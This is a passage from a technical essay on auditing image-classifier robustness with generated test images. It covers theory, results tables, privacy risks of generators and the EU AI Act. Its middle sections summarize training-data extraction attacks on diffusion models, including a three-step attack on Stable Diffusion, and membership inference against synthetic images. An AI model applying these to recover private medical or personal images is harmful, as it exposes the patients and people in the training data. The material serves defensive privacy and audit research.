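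The theorem covers global robustness but not robust accuracy. If every natural image has a minimal perturbation of 0.49 and every generated one 0.51, robust accuracy at 0.5 is 0% on natural images and 100% on generated ones, although $W$ may be only 0.02. The matching argument still gives something weaker. At most a share $W/t$ of the pairs can be more than $t$ apart, so

$$\mathrm{RA}_P(\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\mathrm{RA}_Q(\varepsilon+t)-\frac{W}{t}.$$

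An evaluator who knew $W$ could attack the generated images with perturbations somewhat larger than those of interest and then subtract $W/t$. With $W=0.02$ and $t=0.2$, the evaluator would subtract 10 percentage points.

Sehwag and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data where they could calculate the distance. They modelled each of ten classes as a normal distribution in 128 dimensions and trained a four-layer network to resist attacks. Then they shifted the means and covariances to imitate an imperfect generator. The change in average robustness stayed below the calculated limit. They used the Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages squared distances and takes the root, because it has an exact formula for normal distributions. This distance is never smaller than the one in the theorem, so the check was lenient.

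### Why nobody knows the distance for images

There is no such formula for photographs, and an evaluator has only samples. Two samples can be far apart even when they come from the same distribution, because an image in one rarely has a close match in the other. Sehwag and colleagues measured the distance from generated CIFAR-10 images to the nearest natural image, and the averages for seven generators ranged from 8.96 to 10.10. If these are $L_2$ distances with pixel values from 0 to 1, the smallest is more than four times the largest mean distortion that the CW attack produced for Li and colleagues' 17 classifiers (1.943). A limit of about 9 on the difference between two such distortions would then be useless, because two values below 2 always differ by less than 2.

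Adding samples reduces the error of such an estimate slowly. In $d$ dimensions, the error typically shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ samples, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many samples. Even if CIFAR-10 photographs varied in only 30 independent ways, halving the error would take about a billion times as many images.

Sehwag and colleagues propose a substitute called ARC, which uses a discriminator, a network that classifies images as generated or natural. On unperturbed images, the discriminator's accuracy is too high to be informative. An 18-layer network reached 98.3% on images from the diffusion model DDPM mixed with natural ones, and at least 99.6% for each of six GANs. They therefore let an attacker perturb the images to cause errors, and measured the discriminator's accuracy as the permitted perturbation grew. Accuracy falls towards 50% sooner when the distributions of generated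 and natural images are close. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line.

The distance $W$ is provably at least four times ARC, because an attacker can move both images of a matched pair to the point halfway between them, where no discriminator can distinguish them. An auditor can't use ARC to apply the transfer theorem, because the theorem requires an upper bound on $W$ and ARC gives only a lower bound. Computing ARC also requires natural images.

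ARC seems useful for choosing a generator. For each of the seven generators, Sehwag and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a million generated images and measured its robust accuracy on natural test images under $L_\infty$ attacks.

| Generator | Robust accuracy on natural images | Inception Score | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 9.46 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 10.24 | 0.32 |
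| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 8.34 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 8.51 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 9.17 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 8.47 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 9.16 | 1.55 |

ARC ranks the generators in exactly the right order. The Inception Score, which Li and colleagues used to choose their generator, is off by 1.7 places per generator on average and ranks StyleGAN above DDPM. FID is no more accurate. On this evidence, a diffusion model would have been a better choice than StyleGAN2. Images that are good for training aren't necessarily good for testing, but both kinds have to cover the variety of natural images.

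### The gap on CIFAR-10

The theorem can't give a number, so the best available evidence is the published results for classifiers tested on both kinds of image. For the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers, mean robust accuracy is 74.8% on natural images and 85.6% on generated ones. The ranking also changes, with the RobustBench leader falling to sixth on generated images and the runner-up to eleventh.

The five classifiers that did best on generated images all seem to have been trained with generated images. Li and colleagues state this for one and imply it for two more that differ from it only in their network. The other two come from Sehwag and colleagues, who trained on DDPM images. The next table groups the classifiers by what their developers added to the CIFAR-10 training set. Its last column shows how much smaller the share of failures is on generated images than on natural images.

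| Added training data | Classifiers | Natural images | Generated images | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 5 | 77.3% | 89.2% | 52% |
| More natural images | 3 | 80.5% | 86.3% | 30% |
| Neither, or not stated | 9 | 71.4% | 83.3% | 42% |

Each of the five classifiers trained on generated images has a larger reduction in failures (49% to 55%) than any of the other twelve (26% to 47%). The grouping is uncertain for the classifier listed as Rade, which Li and colleagues describe only as training on wrongly labelled samples. It is in the last group, with a reduction of 44%. Moving it to the group trained on generated images would make the groups overlap slightly but hardly change the averages.

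Comparisons of similar classifiers suggest that something other than training on generated images inflates a classifier's result on generated test images. RobustBench names each classifier after the first author of the paper it comes from. The changes below are in percentage points of robust accuracy.

| Added training data | Comparison | Natural images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| More natural images | Gowal, with and without | +6.0 | −0.8 |
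| More natural images | Augustin (wide network), with and without | +2.5 | −0.2 |
| Generated images | Sehwag against Rice, 18 layers | +6.7 | +6.8 |
| Generated images | Sehwag against Wu, wide network | +3.6 | +4.6 |

Training on generated images raises measured robustness by about the same amount on natural and generated test images, but training on extra natural images raises it only on natural test images. So the ranking on generated test images favours classifiers trained on generated images mostly because their closest competitors were trained on extra natural images and lose that benefit.

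This conclusion rests on few comparisons. With 500 generated images, the difference between two classifiers has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so the true difference behind the measured −0.8 could easily be a small gain but is very unlikely to be a gain of 6 points. The classifiers in the lower two comparisons differ in training method as well as data. The Augustin pair is less clear-cut because that group's method uses images from outside the ten classes by design.

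The test images came from StyleGAN2 and the added training images from DDPM, so none of these classifiers should have trained on the test generator's own output. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) warns about the more serious case where one generator supplies both the training and the test data, and recommends testing on data from other, separately trained generators. That is good advice, but it wouldn't have prevented the reordering here, because both generators were trained on CIFAR-10. An auditor should at least ask the seller which generator, if any, supplied training images. This matters more now than in 2021, because the model that has since taken first place on the RobustBench list was trained partly on diffusion-generated images.

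### GREAT Scores on the two kinds of image

Li and colleagues also computed GREAT Scores on 500 natural test images. Fifteen of the 17 classifiers score higher on generated images, by 9% to 40%, with an average of 22%. The two classifiers with the smallest increases, 9% and 11%, also gained least in robust accuracy. Both were trained with extra natural images.

The other two classifiers each have the same score in both columns, 0.525 for one and 0.227 for the other. Two exact matches to three decimals are unlikely when every other score differs between the columns by at least 0.015. Shah and colleagues got 0.526 and 0.232 for the same two classifiers, apparently on natural images, so the natural-image scores are probably right and someone copied them into the generated-image column by mistake.

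Since all of Shah and colleagues' CIFAR-10 scores appear to come from natural images, they can't show what generated images do to the score.

Despite the higher scores, the ranking by GREAT Score hardly changes. The rank correlation between GREAT Scores on generated and natural images is 0.97, or 0.99 without the two suspicious entries. For AutoAttack, the correlation between the generated-image ranking and RobustBench's is 0.73. The GREAT Score's ranking is probably more stable because the score depends heavily on the scale of each classifier's logits, which stays much the same whatever the images, so the stability is probably not a point in the score's favour.

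The raw score's correlation with RobustBench is 0.66 on natural images and 0.62 on generated ones, so the generator isn't the cause of the weak agreement. Li and colleagues don't report calibrated scores for natural images, so we can't make the same comparison for calibrated scores.

### The gap on ImageNet

On ImageNet the difference seems to be reversed. Four of the five classifiers have robust accuracy 5.7 to 9.2 points lower on generated images than on natural images, and the fifth's is 1.4 points higher.

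However, the two columns may not measure the same thing. The RobustBench figures are for $L_\infty$ attacks, whose perturbations can have an $L_2$ length of about 6.1. Li and colleagues say they ran AutoAttack with an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, and they mention no exception for ImageNet. If they used that limit, their attack was probably much weaker than RobustBench's, and results on generated images should have been far higher. The lower results would then mean that the generated images were much harder to classify or often had the wrong label. If they used the $L_\infty$ limit instead, the columns are comparable, with about 4 points of sampling error in the gap for each classifier. Accuracy on the unattacked generated images would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

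The GREAT Scores allow a second comparison, if Shah and colleagues used natural images here too. For three of the five classifiers, their scores are within 0.005 of those Li and colleagues got on generated images. For the other two, the generated-image scores are lower by 0.041 and 0.087. There is no sign of the increase seen on CIFAR-10.

An auditor therefore can't correct a robustness score from generated images by subtracting a standard amount. For a new kind of image, such as scans, the auditor can't even tell whether the score is too high or too low until someone tests a few classifiers on both generated and real images of that kind.

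### Where the errors come from

A generator may never produce some kinds of natural image, especially unusual ones, a failure known as missing modes. Sehwag and colleagues cite earlier findings that GANs produce convincing images with too little variety. Their own results fit these findings. A network trained without attacks on a million StyleGAN images classified 91.2% of natural test images correctly, compared with 94.8% for one trained on DDPM images.

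Suppose the generator reproduces most natural images perfectly but leaves out a share $u$, and the average classifier fails on every missing image. Explaining the CIFAR-10 gap would then require $85.6\%\times(1-u)=74.8\%$, which gives $u\approx13\%$. For the classifier listed as Rice, the same calculation gives 17%. Real classifiers wouldn't fail on all the missing images, so the true share would have to be higher. Missing images probably aren't the whole explanation, though a generator that makes difficult images too rarely would have the same effect even if it left none out. Truncation, which makes images more typical, could also have this effect.

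*Rare inputs.* Suppose one scan in a thousand shows a rare tumour. A generator trained on 5,000 scans would have seen about five examples. Even if it learned them perfectly, a set of 500 generated scans would contain no such tumour about 61% of the time. Generating more scans makes the tumour more likely to appear, but the generator has still learned it from only about five examples. An average over all patients hardly changes when the rare cases are wrong, so the overall result could be accurate without revealing a complete failure on those patients.

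A conditional generator can help evaluate a model on a rare group, because the evaluator can generate examples of that group directly. A real test set may include so few older Black people, for example, that a model's measured accuracy for them is mostly noise. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues address this problem mainly for tabular data, such as records of people's age, race and income. Their method, 3S Testing, trains a conditional generator on the real test set, generates many records for the small group, and evaluates the model on those. The generator can use patterns from the whole dataset to fill in a small group, and van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues report more accurate estimates than from the real test data alone.

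They measured ordinary performance, not resistance to attacks, and they warn that an imperfect generator can introduce errors. To estimate these errors, they train several generators independently, evaluate the model on data from each, and use the spread of the results as an error bar. An auditor could do the same with GREAT Scores, but the error bar would not reflect mistakes that all the generators share. For example, if they all make too few difficult images, the scores will agree closely but all be too high.

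A generator may reproduce some of its training images almost exactly. CIFAR-10 classifiers are usually trained on the same images, so these near-copies can make a classifier look more robust than it is on new images. If a classifier has a robust accuracy of 95% on its own training images and 75% on new ones, it would score 85% on a generated set in which half the images are near-copies.

Wholesale copying doesn't look like the main cause on CIFAR-10. Sehwag and colleagues measured an average distance of 9.42 between StyleGAN images and their nearest natural images. On the same assumption about pixel values, that is a typical change of about 43 brightness steps out of 255 in each color value of each pixel, which is too large for a near-copy. A minority of the images could still be copies. The generated images may also be new but resemble the training images more than test images do. Anyone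 with the original data could check this by comparing robust accuracy on generated, training and test images.

A generator can still be useful for testing a classifier when both learned from the same images. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) mentions earlier work that predicted a model's test error from images made by GANs trained on the model's own training set. Sharing training images is less of a problem in 3S Testing, because its generator learns from held-out test data. An owner of private scans could likewise train the generator and the classifier on separate scans.

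### Corrections that use a few real labels

An auditor can often get some natural images, but not enough for a whole evaluation. The simplest way to use them is to mix them into the generated test set, but this helps little. Sehwag and colleagues prove that if a share $p$ of the mixture is natural, the limit on the difference shrinks from $W$ to $(1-p)W$, so a mixture with 10% natural images lowers the limit by only a tenth.

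It is better to use the real data to measure the error and then subtract it. Boyeau (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, does this with a technique called prediction-powered inference. "Synthetic" has another meaning there: the inputs are real, and an AI model supplies labels for the many that no person has labelled. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the classifier under test agrees with the AI label on input $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human label. With $N$ inputs that have only AI labels and $n$ that have both, the corrected accuracy is

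$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-a_j).$$

Suppose the classifier agrees with the AI labels on 85% of 10,000 scans. A radiologist labels another 200. On those, the classifier agrees with the AI labels on 172 and with the radiologist on 162, so the AI labels overstate its accuracy by 5 points and the corrected accuracy is 80%. If the choice of label changes whether the classifier is counted as correct on only 14 of the 200 scans, the standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.8 points using the radiologist's labels alone.

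This correction doesn't carry over directly to generated images. It works because each labelled scan has both an $h_j$ and an $a_j$, whereas a generated image has no natural counterpart. Let $G$ be the average result on generated images and $R$ the average on the few real ones. Correcting $G$ by the measured difference gives $G+(R-G)=R$, so $G$ cancels and the auditor is left with the result on the few real images.

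Generated images can still be used to estimate robust accuracy on natural images if the correction comes from other classifiers. Someone who holds the real test set could test several reference classifiers on both kinds of image and publish the average gap without releasing the data. In a rough check of this method on the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers, subtracting the average gap of 10.8 points from each generated-image result leaves a typical error of 2.7 points, which is about as precise as testing on 250 labelled natural images. The largest errors are for the three classifiers trained with more natural images, whose robust accuracy the method underestimates by 3.4 to 5.9 points. The reference classifiers should therefore have similar training data to the classifier being tested.

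Prediction-powered inference can also correct the GREAT Score for its lack of an attack. The auditor would compute the margin score on thousands of generated images, then compute both the score and the CW attack's distortion on a few hundred others. Adding the average difference between distortion and score on the smaller set to the mean score on the larger one would estimate the mean distortion the attack would find on generated images, though still not on natural ones. This estimate would have a smaller standard error than the attack results alone if scores and distortions are correlated across images, but Li and colleagues don't report that correlation.

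A poor AI labeller can make the corrected estimate noisier than an estimate from the human labels alone. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) therefore adjusts the weight of the AI labels as evidence about their accuracy comes in, and uses only real data if they turn out to be inaccurate. The method tests whether a model meets a required standard while limiting the chance of passing one that doesn't. When that limit is low enough, and under mild conditions, the method provably needs no more real data on average than either ignoring the AI labels or using them without the adjustment.

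## Auditing black-box models without private data

An audit with generated images can keep both the data and the model private. The auditor never holds a real scan or face, because the test images come from a generator. The owner keeps the weights, because the auditor only sends images and computes the margin score from the confidences the model returns. These protections are separate, so one can fail while the other holds.

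Generated images also help protect people's privacy from the model's owner. An auditor who tests an online face service with real photographs must send those photographs to the service. Generated faces largely avoid this problem, regardless of how well the GREAT Score measures robustness.

### What the interface has to return

The score depends on the classifier's confidence in the correct class and its highest confidence in any other class. With two classes whose confidences add up to 1, one number is enough, since "male, 0.97" implies 0.03 for female. With more classes, an auditor needs both numbers. If a ten-class service returns only "dog, 0.60" for a picture of a dog, the runner-up's confidence could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.40, and the image's score anywhere from 0.25 to 0.70.

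If the interface returns only labels, the auditor cannot measure a margin. The auditor could treat every answer as fully confident, but the score would then be 1.253 times the accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing still works because it only counts labels, but they used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image.

Rescaled confidences are worse than missing ones because the auditor may not notice them. Suppose a service gives every face a confidence of 0.918 in the correct gender, for a score of 1.048. Dividing its logits by 2.4 lowers the confidence to 0.73 and the score to 0.580, although the service is as hard to fool as before. Those two scores are the highest and lowest overall scores in Li and colleagues' audit of six face-analysis services, so rescaling alone could produce a gap as large as the one between the best and worst service.

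An owner may have good reason to hide a classifier's confidences, because they can help an attacker find out whether a particular image was in the training set. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of synthetic images and privacy, describe these membership inference attacks, which exploit the fact that a model is often more confident on images it was trained on. Hiding confidences doesn't fully solve the problem, because other attacks need only the predicted labels and several queries.

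### Six gender classifiers

Li and colleagues audited the gender predictions of six services. They generated faces with InterFaceGAN, which lets the user control features such as age and eyeglasses. They made 500 faces in each of four groups, used a separate classifier called FAN to label each face male or female, and uploaded the faces to the services. Each score required one query per face, and the whole audit required 12,000.

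| Service | Overall | With eyeglasses | Without eyeglasses | Old | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 1.048 | 0.931 | 1.134 | 1.097 | 1.029 |
| ARSA | 0.953 | 0.739 | 1.082 | 1.033 | 0.958 |
| Luxand | 0.944 | 0.673 | 1.010 | 1.091 | 0.912 |
| DeepFace | 0.872 | 0.763 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 0.774 |
| BetaFace | 0.783 | 0.547 | 0.973 | 0.950 | 0.662 |
| Inferdo | 0.580 | 0.458 | 0.669 | 0.707 | 0.487 |

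The overall score is the average of the four group scores, except for Luxand, whose group scores average 0.922. Swapping two digits would explain the difference exactly, if 0.763 became 0.673 or 1.100 became 1.010. Luxand ranks third either way.

Every service scores lower on faces with eyeglasses, by between 0.203 (Baidu) and 0.426 (BetaFace). Each gap is more than five standard errors, so chance isn't a plausible explanation. Li and colleagues suggest that eyeglasses may be a spurious feature, one that affects the prediction but has nothing to do with gender. They also report a large age gap for BetaFace, Inferdo and DeepFace, and comparable scores across age groups for the other three. This grouping oversimplifies the results, since Luxand's gap (0.179) is much closer to DeepFace's (0.205) than to ARSA's (0.075).

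Comparing groups within one service is more reliable than comparing services, because the service converts logits to confidences the same way for all four groups. But a low score for faces with eyeglasses could still mean that the service makes more mistakes on them, or is less confident about them, without being easier to attack.

### The check against an attack

Li and colleagues checked the scores against an attack on one service, DeepFace. They used Square Attack with a perturbation size of 2 and at most 100 queries per image.

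| DeepFace group | GREAT Score | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.979 | 84.4% |
| Without eyeglasses | 0.969 | 89.0% |
| Young | 0.774 | 72.6% |
| With eyeglasses | 0.763 | 65.8% |

Within each pair (old and young, with and without eyeglasses), the group with the higher score also has the higher accuracy under attack. Score and accuracy would agree in both pairs by chance one time in four. Across all four groups, the two rankings don't quite match, because old faces have the highest score but faces without eyeglasses have the highest accuracy. The scores of these two groups differ by only 0.010, well within sampling error, so the mismatch isn't much evidence against the method.

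More seriously, Li and colleagues don't report DeepFace's accuracy before the attack. If DeepFace's predictions already differed from the labels on 30% of faces with eyeglasses and 8% of those without, the attack would have changed little, and the check would mostly show that the score follows ordinary accuracy. The attack was also weak, because it used only 100 queries. DeepFace is open source, so they could have run a gradient-based attack, which would have been a much better test.

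### Whose labels and whose faces

The scores measure agreement with FAN, so if FAN mislabels more faces with eyeglasses, every service will look worse on them. Suppose a service does equally well on correctly labelled faces in both groups and scores zero wherever FAN is wrong. Even if FAN made no errors on faces without eyeglasses, it would have to mislabel 18% of those with eyeglasses to explain Baidu's whole gap and 44% to explain BetaFace's. The services were presumably tested on the same faces and labels, so label errors alone can't explain every gap, but they could have widened all of them.

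The groups may also contain different proportions of men and women, which Li and colleagues don't report. If a service returns higher confidence scores for men, a group with more men will score higher regardless of age or eyewear. An auditor could avoid much of this problem by generating each face once, editing its latent vector to add eyeglasses, and comparing the scores for the two versions.

InterFaceGAN was trained on the celebrity portraits in CelebA-HQ. Professionals often photograph celebrities in good light, while a service's customers may upload webcam pictures, so the generated faces may be easier to classify than the customers' pictures. For scans without a comparable public collection, the owner would have to train the generator on private data.

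### How generators leak their training images

A generator trained on private images may reproduce some of them. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, gave the best-known early demonstration. They attacked Stable Diffusion in three steps:

1. Find the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training set, and take their captions.
2. Generate 500 images from each caption.
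3. Flag a caption if at least ten of its 500 images are nearly identical, since independent draws should differ.

The attack recovered photographs of individual people as well as company logos. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) reports 94 confirmed copies under a strict distance limit, or 109 by manual inspection. That is a tiny share of 350,000 captions, but a low rate doesn't protect the privacy of a patient whose scan is among the copies. Duplicated images are much more likely to be copied, and a hospital may have many nearly identical scans of the same patient.

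Nasr and colleagues also trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10. They found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.6% of the training set, among about a million generated images. They needed the training set to recognise the copies, so an outsider might not know which generated images show real data. But somebody who already had a patient's scan could recognise a copy of it.

Carlini and colleagues found that diffusion models leak more than twice as much training data as GANs. This complicates robustness testing, because the generator that makes the better test set may also leak more of its training data. In Sehwag and colleagues' comparison, the diffusion model represented natural images better than any of the GANs did.

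Removing duplicates from the training set helps but isn't a complete defence. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted images with far less computation and found largely intact copies even in the output of systems trained on deduplicated data. Fine-tuning a public generator on a few private scans doesn't solve the problem either. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attack that recovers training images from fine-tuned models when the attacker has the weights.

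Sharma and Martiniani's method requires no captions or knowledge of the training data. They add enough noise to an image to obscure most of it, use the model to remove the noise, and repeat this thousands of times. The process tends to settle on particular images, many of which are memorised training images. One run stayed on an image of a furnished room with a yellow chair for over 2,000 cycles. Earlier researchers had traced the same scene to duplicated training images.

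This attack requires control over the denoising steps, so a hospital could block it by giving the auditor finished images instead of the generator. But then the hospital could leave out difficult images. The auditor could guard against that by choosing the latent vectors and having a trusted third party rerun the generator on some of them.

### Leakage from the images alone

Chung and colleagues measured what an attacker can learn from released synthetic images without access to the generator. They trained generators on small private sets and made three synthetic images for each real one. The attacker compares a candidate image with all the released images and uses its average similarity to the closest ones to judge whether it was in the training set. As a worst case, they assume the attacker also has examples of training and non-training images to learn from.

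The attack on released images is scored by the share of training images it identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of other images. Guessing would identify 1%. For CelebA faces, the reported share is 8.7%, against 1.2% for an attack on a classifier trained on synthetic images. Releasing only such a classifier doesn't help an auditor, who needs images. When a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion generated the released images, the attack identified 7.9% of the training images for skin lesions and 15.3% for chest X-rays.

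An X-ray flagged by the attack is more likely to have been used for training if a larger share of the candidates were. Suppose 2,000 of 200,000 candidate X-rays were used for training. At the chest X-ray rate, the attack flags 306 of those and 1,980 others, so 13% of the flagged X-rays were used for training. If half of the candidates had been used, 94% of the flagged X-rays would be from the training set. If everyone in the training set had the same disease, learning that a person's X-ray was in it can reveal their diagnosis.

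These rates are averages, and unusual patients may be at much greater risk. Zhao and Zhang (2025) tested this kind of risk in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, using deliberately mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, which models tend to memorise. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the private images, used it to generate a variation of each one, and trained a classifier on the variations. An attack on the classifier identified 12.65% of the mislabelled images used in training and wrongly flagged 0.1% of those that were not.

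When Zhao and Zhang generated images from text alone, rather than from a private image, the attack did little better than guessing. This is encouraging because a robustness audit can also generate images from noise and a class label. But their generator, Stable Diffusion, had already been trained on a huge public collection, and they don't establish what would happen with a generator trained from scratch on private data.

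Looking at synthetic images isn't enough to tell whether they leak private data. Zhao and Zhang tested one method whose images closely resembled the private ones, yet the attack had a low success rate. Another method's images looked completely different from the private ones but still leaked information about them to a classifier trained on the synthetic images.

### Differential privacy

A data owner who wants a proved limit on leakage can train the generator with differential privacy, which restricts how much any one record can affect the result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

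$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{b}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+q .$$

Here $b$ is the privacy budget and $q$ is a very small allowance for failure (the literature writes them as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$). The standard method, DP-SGD, limits the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise at every training step. The privacy guarantee also covers everything made from the generator, however many images the auditor draws.

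If $q$ is negligible and $b=1$, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of records outside the training set can identify at most 2.7% of those in it. At $b=10$ the limit rises to more than 99.99%, which is practically no guarantee. Chung and colleagues tested private generators with budgets from 10 to 500, so the privacy definition doesn't guarantee the low attack rates they measured, and a better attack could raise them.

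Protecting privacy can greatly reduce image quality. On the skin-lesion data, the attack identified only 3.6% of the training images behind one private generator, DP-Sinkhorn. But a classifier trained on DP-Sinkhorn's images was 56.7% accurate, compared with 73.4% for one trained on real images and about 41% for always guessing the most common of the three diseases. Another private method, based on Stable Diffusion, kept its images realistic.

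Zhao and Zhang's results favor training with DP-SGD. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way directly on the private images reached 83.26% accuracy, slightly above the 82.64% for one trained on diffusion images, and the attack's success fell from 12.65% to 0.40%. Chung and colleagues found instead that classifiers trained on synthetic images often balanced accuracy and privacy better. Their datasets had at most 2,000 images, and the noise in DP-SGD does more damage when there are fewer images to average over, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither study measured adversarial robustness on images from a private generator.

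The hospital also has to decide what counts as a record. If each scan is a separate record, a patient with ten scans has much weaker protection than the stated privacy budget implies. Treating all of a patient's scans as one record fixes this but requires more noise. Either way, a tumour that appears in five patients can have little effect on the generator, which will probably draw it badly or not at all. The auditor most needs to test the classifier on these patients, who are also the easiest to identify.

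### Choosing a generator

| Arrangement | Whose privacy is at risk | Image quality | Relevance to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public generator | People in the public data | Usually the best available | Poor, unless the public images resemble the hospital's |
| Generator trained by the data owner | The owner's patients | Depends on how many scans the owner has | Good for common cases |
| The same, with differential privacy | The owner's patients, within a proved limit | Lower, sometimes much lower | Weaker, especially for rare cases |

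Which generator to use depends on the type of scan. Chest X-rays are a favourable case because the data Chung and colleagues used comes from CheXpert, a large public collection. An auditor could train a generator on it without the seller's help, and that generator would expose none of the seller's patients. For a rare type of scan with no public collection, the owner's generator may be the only relevant one. In that case, it makes sense for the owner to release a few thousand finished images but not the generator's weights.

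The owner can also test a generator for leaks before releasing anything. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, lists auditing with canaries among the defences that Nasr and colleagues proposed. The owner adds specially made images, the canaries, to the training data and checks whether an attack can detect them. The survey warns that this test may underestimate leakage in models that leak little, so an attack's failure to detect the canaries doesn't prove that the generator is safe.

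### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a system can't examine it properly. They could run stronger attacks and study how the system reaches its answers if they had its weights and gradients. Documents about its training and deployment would also let them look for problems that queries are unlikely to reveal.

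Black-box tests can overstate a classifier's robustness. In Kollovieh and colleagues' comparison, undefended classifiers looked far more robust under the black-box Square Attack than under a gradient attack with the same $L_2$ limit. The GREAT Score doesn't solve this problem because its claimed guarantee fails.

Black-box tests are usually defended because auditors often have no other access. Nobody outside Baidu can demand its model's weights, for example, but outsiders can query its service without the company's cooperation. A successful attack shows conclusively that the service is fragile, because the altered image fools the real system. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, so black-box tests can't certify that a service is robust.

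A hospital about to buy a classifier has more bargaining power than a stranger querying a public service, because it can make access to the model a condition of the purchase. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can access a model's internals without being given the weights, either by working under contract in a secure environment or by using an interface that returns gradients. The seller could keep its scans private and still let the auditor run AutoAttack on generated ones.

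### Synthetic data in the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 5 allows providers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive personal data, such as health or biometric data, to detect and correct bias. One condition is that they can't do this effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.

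This gives providers a legal reason to try generated images first when they look for differences between groups, as in the eyeglasses comparison. It doesn't establish that generated images are good enough for testing robustness, which falls under Article 15. That article covers adversarial examples but doesn't mention synthetic data.

Article 10(3) also requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, with no exception for synthetic data. A provider that replaced real test scans with generated ones would still need real scans to show that the generated ones represent the patients the system is meant for.
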